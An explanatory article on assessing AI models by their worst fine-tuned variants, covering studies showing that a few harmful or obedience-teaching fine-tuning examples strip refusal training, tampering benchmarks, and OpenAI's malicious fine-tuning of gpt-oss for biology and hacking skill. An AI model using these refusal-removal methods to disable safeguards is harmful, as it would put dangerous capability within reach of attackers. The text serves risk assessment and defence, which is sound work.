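# Objections to Judging Deployed Models by Their Worst Fine-Tuned Variants

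## What a worst-case fine-tuned variant is and why assessors test one

A worst-case variant of an AI model is the most dangerous version that a specified actor could produce by training the model further. Some risk assessments judge a model by that version instead of the one its developer released. The two can differ a great deal, so readers need to know which one a risk estimate describes. The argument for testing the worst-case variant goes back to a 2023 experiment on large language models.

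### Fine-tuning, refusal training and who holds the weights

A developer builds a language model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and so acquires its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset to change its behavior or skills. The dataset usually consists of example requests, each paired with the response the trainer wants, and training shifts the weights so that those responses become more probable. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, where θ stands for the original weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimizes

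$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here a_i is the desired response in the i-th of m examples, u_i is the user's message, and s_i is the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The sum has no term for preserving what the model learned earlier, so training on examples that conflict with an earlier behavior overrides that behavior.

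Most people who fine-tune models do so for ordinary reasons, such as getting a fixed output format or better results on a specialized task. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of minority languages, for which no central developer is likely to make hundreds of separate versions.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers do it after pretraining, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of sample answers guide the model's training. It is itself a form of fine-tuning, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify it that way in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. It mostly changes what the model will do rather than what it can do, so a model that declines to write malware may still be able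 to write it.

Hosted fine-tuning is one of two ways people can fine-tune a model. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer an address for sending requests to the fine-tuned model. The provider keeps the weights, and it can screen the data before training and cut off access afterwards. In the service that Qi and colleagues used, the only training setting customers could change was the number of passes through the data.

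An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, a developer that makes the weights public can no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse to a source. Fixes reach only those who choose to install them, and no one can undo the release.

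Fine-tuning can raise risk by removing refusals or by adding harmful skill, and it is useful to distinguish the two. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses the term "anti-refusal training" for making a model comply with requests it used to decline, and "domain-specific capability training" for making it better at something dangerous, such as biology or computer intrusion. Harmful skill can also be a by-product of legitimate training, since a model trained for security work learns things an attacker could use.

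Removing refusals and adding skill also differ in cost. A trainer can remove refusals for very little money, as the next experiment showed. To add skill, a trainer needs good data in the field, people who understand it, and often a lot of computing power. Wallace and colleagues, testing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, assumed an adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for this. The definition of a worst-case variant therefore has to name an actor, because the worst variant a teenager can make from a model differs from the worst a well-funded laboratory can make.

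### The 2023 study

In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 models, which let others fine-tune those too. Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford wanted to know whether refusal training survived fine-tuning.

They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's own policies prohibit. They gave these to each model before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the most harmful grade. The table gives that rate for the main training sets.

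| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

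(The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

The study became famous for the result in the first row. Fine-tuning on ten examples, for which OpenAI's public service charged less than $0.20, undid most of the refusal training the company had given the model. On the Llama model, training on the same ten examples took five small updates to the weights. The researchers kept the training examples separate from the test instructions, so the results showed that the models had become compliant in general rather than simply memorizing ten bad answers.

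Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) discuss their own result in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They point out that they never trained the models on the tasks they then tested. They interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning removed the guardrails and exposed behavior that was already there.

<!-- Correction: delete the opening clause "Four of the authors' colleagues and employers aside," in the paragraph above, which is a drafting error. The sentence should begin "The best gloss on this result comes from the group itself." -->

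The study is therefore evidence about refusals, and it doesn't show that ten examples can teach a model chemistry. The grading is also limited, because GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the usage policy, and an answer can do that without being much use to a criminal. Some of the prohibited categories, such as political campaigning, are far from catastrophic.

The lower rows of the table show fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. Researchers use the standard datasets Alpaca and Dolly to make models more helpful. Both weakened refusals, though much less than the hostile datasets did. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with caution. Later work, reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), attributes the fragility to shallow refusal training, which mainly affects the first few words of a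 response and a small part of the weights.

It is less clear how large the accidental effect is today. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the damage from ordinary harmless data "comparatively modest" in small Llama and Qwen models, and noticed that some supposedly harmless datasets contain examples that moderation software flags. They also found that certain harmless data weaken refusals far more than the rest. In tests by Li and colleagues, purely harmless samples also compromised safety, but the success of attacks in general depended heavily on the model. The effect is real, but the 2023 percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models.

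### What has happened since

OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the original experiment used, and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations new to the service on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

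Before that, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had become harder to abuse with older attacks. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that, on the later model GPT-4o, OpenAI blocked an openly harmful dataset and the obedience attack succeeded about 1% of the time. A newer attack, costing about $85, succeeded 57% of the time.

Open-weight models have hardly become more resistant to tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched for the most damaging settings for each. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason well is not much of a threat. At least one attack on each model raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though other researchers had specially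 hardened five of the models.

### From the findings to the test

In their Stanford brief, Henderson and colleagues disputed OpenAI's argument that models like GPT-3.5 are not high-risk when the provider excludes dangerous uses and takes reasonable precautions. They said that selling customization is at odds with those precautions. They concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is "much closer" to an open one in risk, and that policymakers should worry less about the distinction between the two.

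"Much closer" is imprecise, and the brief doesn't quantify the remaining gap. It does concede that future defenses may work better for closed models, though with some loss of customer privacy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, arguing that safeguards can be removed from closed models too, but that removing them is far cheaper and irreversible when the weights are public. The claim about price is weakened by a hosted attack that cost under $0.20. The claim about irreversibility is stronger, because a provider can switch off a model on its own servers but not a downloaded copy.

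*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the same finding for the opposite purpose, arguing that restricting open weights is misguided because commercial models with fine-tuning share the weakness. So the similarity between open and closed models does not by itself settle whether assessors should be stricter with closed models or more lenient with open ones.

It does support a change in what gets tested. Developers of open-weight models used to estimate harm by reporting how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues see "one key flaw" in this method, which is that it studies the released version. If an attacker can get a version that never refuses for a few dollars, they have no reason to use the original, so its refusal rate doesn't measure what they could do. To measure that, an assessor must make the altered version, or something close to it, and test it.

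OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts the conclusion for open weights and calls for tests of a reasonable range of modifications that a malicious party could feasibly make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does the same, but adds that such testing is still uncommon and that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

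Because refusals can be removed cheaply, assessors have good reason to measure a model with its refusals off. That is a weaker reason to measure the model after expensive training in a dangerous field, because the risk there depends on whether anyone with the means would bother. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, which is a reason to test the versions that ordinary customers produce. Those versions are not the worst case: fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset led to a harmfulness rate of 31.8%, while fine-tuning it on ten hostile examples led to 88.8%. If the model is hosted, an attacker also has to get the altered version past a provider who may be watching, and then keep access to it.

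Four objections press on these gaps:

1. Judging models by their worst variants treats every model as maximally dangerous, and so fails to tell the more dangerous from the less.
2. It ignores the power of a provider that hosts fine-tuned models to monitor them and to revoke access.
3. It blurs the developer's responsibility for a model with the attacker's responsibility for altering it.
4. It penalizes providers for offering customization, which most customers use for legitimate ends.

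A reviewer reading such an assessment has to decide how much, if at all, each of the four should lower the risk estimate.

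## Establish which worst-case standard is being applied

"Worst case" can mean at least three things in a risk assessment, and the four objections don't apply equally to all of them. An objection that defeats an assessment written to one standard may be irrelevant under another, so a reviewer should identify which standard the assessor used before giving any objection weight.

### Three standards

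Under the strict standard, an assessor judges every model by its worst-case variant as if the attacker held the weights, whether the developer published them or keeps them on its own servers.

An assessor using the access-matched standard looks for the worst variant someone could obtain through the access the provider grants, with the provider's protections running. For a hosted model, those protections include data screening, monitoring and revocation (withdrawing a fine-tuned model or a customer's access to it).

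The two-figure standard calls for two results side by side: the risk with no protections and the risk with them.

Some notation shows how the first two are related. Fix an actor with a given budget and level of skill. Let V be the set of variants this actor could make with the weights in hand, and D(v) the harm they could do with variant v. Let V_a be the set they could make through access of type a, and D_a(v) the harm they could do with v before the provider stopped them. Then

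$$R_{\text{strict}} = \max_{v \in V} D(v) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{matched}}(a) = \max_{v \in V_a} D_a(v)$$

The access type a appears only on the right, so the strict figure is the same for a model behind an API (an interface through which customers send requests to the provider's servers) as for one that anyone can download. The access-matched figure normally can't exceed the strict one. When the developer publishes the weights, V_a becomes V and the provider can no longer stop anyone, so the two figures are equal.

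The strict standard is reliably the harsher one only if the assessor has in mind an attacker with good hardware. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A hosted service supplies the computing power, so an attacker without much money might get a more dangerous variant from a hosted service than from weights they can't run.

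Nobody observes either maximum directly. Assessors report the worst variant they managed to make, so even a strict assessment can underestimate the maximum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs before release, treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because techniques for drawing out capability keep improving.

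### One model offered in three ways

In a hypothetical assessment, a model is tested on 100 tasks that a weapons-maker would want help with. Test attackers who can only send requests through an API get useful help on 10 tasks, despite the provider's filters. Attackers who use the provider's fine-tuning service get a dataset past the screening and receive help on 35 tasks before the provider cuts them off. Attackers who have the weights remove the refusals, add specialist training and get help on 60 tasks.

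| How people get the model | Strict | Access-matched | Two-figure (without protections / with them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, no fine-tuning | 60 | 10 | 60 / 10 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | 60 | 35 | 60 / 35 |
| Downloadable weights | 60 | 60 | 60 / 60 |

In this example, a two-figure assessment contains both of the others and leaves open which number should drive the decision. The gap between the two numbers also shows how much the provider's protections matter. With 60 and 10, the case for releasing the model through the API depends almost entirely on those protections, so a reviewer should spend most of their time checking how well they were tested. If the numbers were 12 and 10 instead, the protections would make little difference.

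The bottom row is 60 under every standard because the attacker removes refusal training, the main protection built into the weights. Arguing about the standard is therefore pointless for an open-weight model. To lower the number in that row, a developer has to change what information the model contains. Tse and colleagues rate filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data as one of the most durable defenses available, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. Filtering reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker can still supply the missing information while using the model.

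The scores measure capability. A risk estimate also needs the chance that somebody tries and the harm that would follow.

### Which objections apply to which standard

The complaint that assessors ignore monitoring and revocation is a good objection to the strict column, because it is odd to give 60 to a model that customers can't modify at all. The complaint fails as stated against the access-matched column, because the 10 and the 35 already reflect the provider's protections. A critic can still say that the assessor gave those protections too little credit, but that is a dispute about measurement. The complaint works against a two-figure assessment only if decision-makers read the first number and skip the second.

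The complaint about penalizing customization, by contrast, applies only to the access-matched standard. When a provider starts offering fine-tuning, its estimate rises from 10 to 35 under that standard but stays at 60 under the strict one. Because the two complaints concern different standards, a reviewer who receives both in the same memo should ask its author which standard they have in mind.

Both complaints would apply to a hybrid standard under which an assessor judges closed models as deployed until the provider offers fine-tuning, and from then on as if the weights were public. The example model would jump from 10 to 60 on the day the fine-tuning service opened, with no credit for screening or revocation. The "much closer" verdict of Henderson and colleagues is similar to this standard but less extreme.

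The objection that worst-case testing treats every model as maximally dangerous is partly right about the strict standard. Under that standard, every row is 60, so differences in access disappear, but differences between models can remain because a weaker model might have 20 in every row.

The objection about responsibility hardly depends on which standard is applied, because it concerns who should answer for the 35 or the 60.

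### Testing without protections is not the strict standard

A two-figure assessment is easily mistaken for a strict one, because both start with a test of the unprotected model. One example is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, which is the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers that sign it commit to "model elicitation", meaning technical work to bring out everything a model can do, and the listed methods include fine-tuning. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the scenario under assessment. Where appropriate, they must also give their testers the version with the fewest safety mitigations. In the Code, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so a provider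 can't assess only the finished release.

A reader who stopped there would call the Code strict, and would apply that label to closed models as much as open ones. But signatories then have to use the results in ways that depend on access:

- Their safeguards must hold up against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".
- They must estimate the probability of harm as well as its severity.
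- Their report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk with the model "fully elicited".

That last requirement is almost an explicit statement of the two-figure standard. The Code sensibly links the two figures. The more a provider's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including under fine-tuning attacks. The provider must also add a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full capability and for safeguards that attackers bypass or disable.

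"Fully elicited" can mean different things because the minimum effort depends on the misuser in the scenario. If one provider assumes a lone student and another assumes a funded laboratory, they could report quite different unprotected figures for similar models. Reviewers should check the scenarios before comparing the figures.

OpenAI similarly separates the test from the verdict. It has long treated fine-tuning as a way to measure models' capabilities, and observed in its first framework, from 2023, that fine-tuning may draw them out better. Under the 2025 framework, the company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract. One report covers the results, and a second covers the safeguards, how well each works, and the risk that remains. An internal advisory group then weighs the two reports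 together, along with the risk that other companies' models already create.

In that framework's change log, OpenAI calls its old way of checking safeguards "flawed". It used to rerun the capability tests on the protected model, and it now prefers to test each safeguard separately. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score even if a determined attacker could get past its refusals within an hour. So the second figure in the example, the 10, deserves little trust if an assessor got it by rerunning the test with the refusals on.

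OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit California and EU law, keeps the same structure. OpenAI adjusts safeguards to how it releases a model and judges the remaining risk with those safeguards in place. It also reports having treated models as past a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This precaution concerns the models' capabilities and doesn't assume that attackers have the weights.

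Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, commits the company to regular reports that analyze, for each threat, the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) first identifies the capability levels at which a model without additional mitigations could pose a severe risk. Google DeepMind then prepares mitigation plans for models that reach those levels.

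Chemical safety regulators in the United States adopted a similar pairing in the 1990s. Under 40 CFR 68.25, a plant operator must model a worst-case release and may count only passive safeguards that would survive the accident, such as dikes and enclosures, which work without people or power. Under 40 CFR 68.28, the operator models alternative scenarios that are more likely to happen, and may also count active safeguards such as sprinklers and shutoff systems. Filtered pretraining data resembles a dike because it works without anyone monitoring it. Monitoring and revocation resemble the shutoff system. The parallel is imperfect because an attacker, unlike a chemical leak, searches for gaps in the safeguards, so an assessor can't count an AI provider's active safeguards based on how they perform on an ordinary day.

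### The gap around hosted fine-tuning

Tse and colleagues give the plainest rule for judging open and closed models differently. An assessor should judge an open-weight model by the capability a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. The assessor can judge a proprietary model by the deployed system "as the provider intends it to run", with its system prompts, refusal training and monitoring. This is an access-matched standard, and in the example it yields 60 for the downloadable weights and 10 for the plain API. As they say, an open-weight model should therefore count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

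The rule runs into trouble in the middle row. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model to remove its refusals is not running it as the provider intends, yet the rule, read literally, still gives that model a 10, although attackers got 35. Elsewhere in the same framework, Tse and colleagues concede that fine-tuning services can override guardrails in hosted models. They were writing for developers who release weights, so the gap is forgivable, but their sentence about proprietary models doesn't justify dismissing an assessment of a hosted fine-tuning service.

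OpenAI's 2025 framework addresses this more fully, though unevenly. Testers are supposed to tailor their efforts to the access attackers will have, and the only example given is fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. There is no matching instruction for a hosted service. However, if OpenAI enables fine-tuning on an existing model or releases its weights, the model is due for another review if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI also counts control over who gets fine-tuning access as a possible safeguard.

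According to one footnote, when OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it has found to be below its "High" danger threshold, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. That seems reasonable for a model far below the threshold, but less so for one just under it, because training in a dangerous field could raise the model's capability above the threshold. If an assessor applies this reasoning to customers' fine-tunes, the reviewer should ask how close the base model came to the threshold.

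Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for customer fine-tuning. In its industry-wide recommendations, the company asks developers for a strong argument that "product surfaces" or theft of model weights won't make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. On an ordinary reading, a fine-tuning service is a product surface, so the access-matched standard would apply and the 35 would be the relevant number.

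### Who applies the strict standard to closed models

None of the frameworks from the European Commission, Concordia AI and Z.AI, OpenAI or Anthropic applies this standard. In all four, the verdict on a closed model depends partly on access or safeguards, even where testers must first switch the safeguards off. The complaint that worst-case testing ignores a provider's control over its own servers is therefore mistaken as a criticism of these documents.

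Something like the strict standard does apply when theft is considered, because an attacker who steals a closed model's weights has the same access as if the model were open. At its more serious thresholds, Anthropic asks developers to consider stolen weights that the thief has modified, which is exactly the strict scenario. But Anthropic relies on security to make theft unlikely and doesn't assume it has already happened. When the company revised its policy in May 2025, it judged that large numbers of people were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board) than through theft.

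The European Commission's Code similarly requires a provider to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, and exempts a model if a more capable one is already free to download. If an assessment of a closed model reports a figure of 60, a reviewer should check whether the assessor assumed the weights had been stolen. If so, the assessor should also give the probability of theft.

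Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came closest among individuals to demanding stricter testing. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler criticized OpenAI's updated framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler otherwise welcomed the update. The criticism is about which versions a company should test. A company could test those versions under any of the three standards, so the criticism doesn't commit Adler to judging hosted models as if their weights were public.

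*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, so the four frameworks cover only part of the field. A consultant or an insurer could also devise a harsher test than any of them. A particular assessment may well apply the strict standard, and in that case the objections to it deserve consideration.

The frameworks also change, so when an assessor cites one as authority, a reviewer should check which version the assessor relied on. OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when it rated a model "Critical" for cyber capability for the first time (*Path to Astra*). But it had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

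### Finding the standard in an assessment

The methods section usually isn't enough to identify the standard, because a test with refusals turned off is consistent with all three. It does show whether the assessor gave the attacker the weights, a fine-tuning service with its screening turned on, or just an API. The conclusion shows which result the assessor relied on.

If the weights are public, the choice of standard makes no difference, so a reviewer has no reason on this ground to lower the estimate. If the model is closed and the conclusion rests on a test that assumed possession of the weights, with no mention of theft or of the provider's protections, the assessor has used the strict standard, and the estimate is probably too high for the access on offer. The reviewer can't work out the correction from the strict figure alone. In the example, the same strict figure of 60 should be lowered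 by 50 points for the plain API but by 25 for the fine-tuning service. The reviewer should therefore ask the assessor for the missing figure, measured by people who tried to get past the protections, rather than subtract a round percentage.

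## Check whether the test tells dangerous models from less dangerous ones

If a few dollars of fine-tuning can remove the refusals from almost any open-weight model, then almost any such model has a variant that will attempt whatever a criminal asks. Worst-case assessment therefore seems to treat every model as maximally dangerous. A test that gave the same rating to a tiny model on a phone and to the strongest model available would not help anyone decide which of them to release.

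The argument holds for only some tests, depending on whether the assessor scores how willing the fine-tuned model is to help or how good its help is. Published results often mix the two.

### Compliance and capability

A compliance measure records how often a model attempts a harmful request instead of declining it. A capability measure records how well the model does a dangerous task when it tries. If c is the probability that the model attempts the task and k the probability that it succeeds once it attempts it, the chance that a user gets working help is

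$$S = c \times k$$

Developers use refusal training to push c toward 0, but attackers who hold the weights can push it back to nearly 1, whichever model they start from. After fine-tuning, c therefore hardly varies between models, and the objection is correct about assessors who report it. Assessors who report S after fine-tuning are in effect reporting k, which varies a great deal.

Worst-case testing can even make models easier to tell apart. Suppose two models both score 0% on a weapons benchmark because they refuse every question. After fine-tuning removes their refusals, one scores 15% and the other 60%, a difference the ordinary test didn't show.

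The formula doesn't show that fine-tuning can reduce k while raising c. Like TamperBench, *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps its general capability. An assessor needs to report compliance and capability for the same variant, because combining the highest compliance score from one variant with the highest capability score from another would describe a model that nobody has made.

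The TamperBench results from Hossain and colleagues show how little compliance scores separate models. Every model they attacked ended up with a high harmfulness score, even one with only 0.6 billion parameters. The automated grader rated each answer for compliance, specificity and how convincing it was. An answer can be specific and convincing but wrong, so the score is closer to a measure of compliance than of capability. TamperBench is good for its intended purpose of comparing how well safeguards resist tampering, but it doesn't rank models by how dangerous they are.

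Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarizes a 2026 test of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert needed less than $500 of computing and about ten hours to cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. That result alone reveals little about K2.5 in particular. The more useful finding is that the altered model appeared to keep nearly all of K2.5's capabilities, so its danger depends on how capable K2.5 was to begin with.

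Its successor, Kimi K3, shows how much models' capabilities can differ when refusals don't interfere. In a preliminary evaluation that the US standards agency NIST published in 2026, testers switched off the system-level safeguards on American closed models to measure their maximum capability. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24% on a benchmark of developing working exploits from known software vulnerabilities. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but on 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine it never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average.

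Nobody fine-tuned the models for that evaluation, so the scores aren't worst cases. But they are evidence against the claim that all models without refusals are equally dangerous.

Compliance scores are more informative about hosted models, because the provider's protections can keep c low even after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Under an access-matched standard, the success rates of the attacks on GPT-4o therefore provide some evidence about OpenAI's screening, but they don't measure how much a successful attacker would gain.

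If an assessment rests on compliance alone, a reviewer should ask for a capability score from the same variant rather than lower the risk estimate by some percentage. The assessor hasn't measured the size of the danger, and the true figure could be low or high. If the assessment already rests on capability, this objection gives no reason to lower the estimate.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, is the fullest published example of a capability test after hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI calls the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT), which means deliberately training a model toward harmful capability to measure how capable it can become. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests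 before release.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success), the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on an existing one. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models and worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

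The study first removed gpt-oss's refusals. Refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This result alone would have shown only that gpt-oss resembles every other open model.

#### Biology

The researchers then trained the model on biology tasks and on using a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially improves scores in this field. They measured the result with four benchmarks. For the comparison with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, they used a version without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from it through jailbreaks.

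| Benchmark | What it tests | Human expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, by multiple choice | 80% | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three rivals |
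| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols | From 12 experts with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

The Gryphon benchmark illustrates the formula above. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning the model passed the expert baseline. A reader could not have learned what the model knew from the first score alone. Refusal was never much of an obstacle when the task was finding errors in protocols, and the model fell short of the experts on that task even after training aimed at that weakness.

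Outside tests that OpenAI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were slightly less reassuring. Averaged across four more benchmarks, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

#### Cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, which they had kept out of training, the improvement was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3. The other methods they tried added at most four percentage points.

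The original model never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this sort of work, so a bit more training on hacking made little difference.

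Even when the model was willing to help and the attacker had a million-dollar budget, the model remained mediocre at hacking. This is probably the study's best evidence against the objection, because it shows that the worst-case version of a model isn't necessarily maximally dangerous.

Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced group searching public source code for flaws, but might deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live network. Evaluators should therefore report a worst-case score together with the number of attempts the test allowed.

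#### The decision to release

OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. Since the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, the company concluded that gpt-oss was below the threshold too. It also concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. In the abstract of the later conference version, for ICLR 2026, Wallace and colleagues instead make a claim about harm, writing that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Benchmark scores alone are not enough to support that claim.

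An obvious weakness of the comparison with other open models is that OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. It included Perplexity Deep Research, apparently a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing, to estimate how much extra tools could help an open model. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst cases.

This bias was fairly harmless for OpenAI's purpose, because fine-tuning the rivals would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition. It matters more for a reviewer who wants to rank models. A table that compares one developer's worst case with another's ordinary release will make the more conscientious developer's model look more dangerous, only because that developer ran the harder test. Before using a comparison, the reviewer should check that the assessor treated each model the same way.

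#### Why the scores are out of date

The 2025 scores are too outdated to judge a current model by. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter off, and they beat all of SecureBio's expert human scores on tests of biological knowledge. Being weaker than o3 was some reassurance in August 2025, but o3 is a very low standard of comparison now that OpenAI has rated a model "Critical" for cyber capability.

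The age of the tests also makes it harder to tell models apart. A capability test separates models only if some pass and some fail. In the gpt-oss study, every model scored 0% in the emulated computer networks unless it received hints, so that test couldn't have shown which was the better attacker. If several models now beat every expert on a biology test, that test is too easy to show which of them is the most dangerous. A critic who saw the near-perfect scores could fairly complain that the assessment treats all the models alike, but the assessor could fix this by using a harder test.

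### When the worst case is too low

Worst-case tests can understate danger, although the objection is based on the assumption that they overstate it. An outside review of the gpt-oss study gives the best account of how tests can understate danger.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and published its account in October 2025. It had seen an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. METR judged that OpenAI implemented five of those six and partly addressed the other. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the totals in METR's table come to eight. OpenAI adopted only two of the six suggestions for additional tests.

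The review improved the study. OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, reran every model, and added training data that more closely resembled the benchmark. These changes mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts, so a somewhat better score there could have changed the verdict. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, so a model can be below o3 and still be close to that threshold.

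OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to state clear criteria for rating a model High. It replied at first that it judges holistically, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. So an outside reader can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but can't see how far either model was from the threshold for High or check OpenAI's rating. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, from July 2026, makes the broader complaint that developers measure safety privately and against standards they set themselves.

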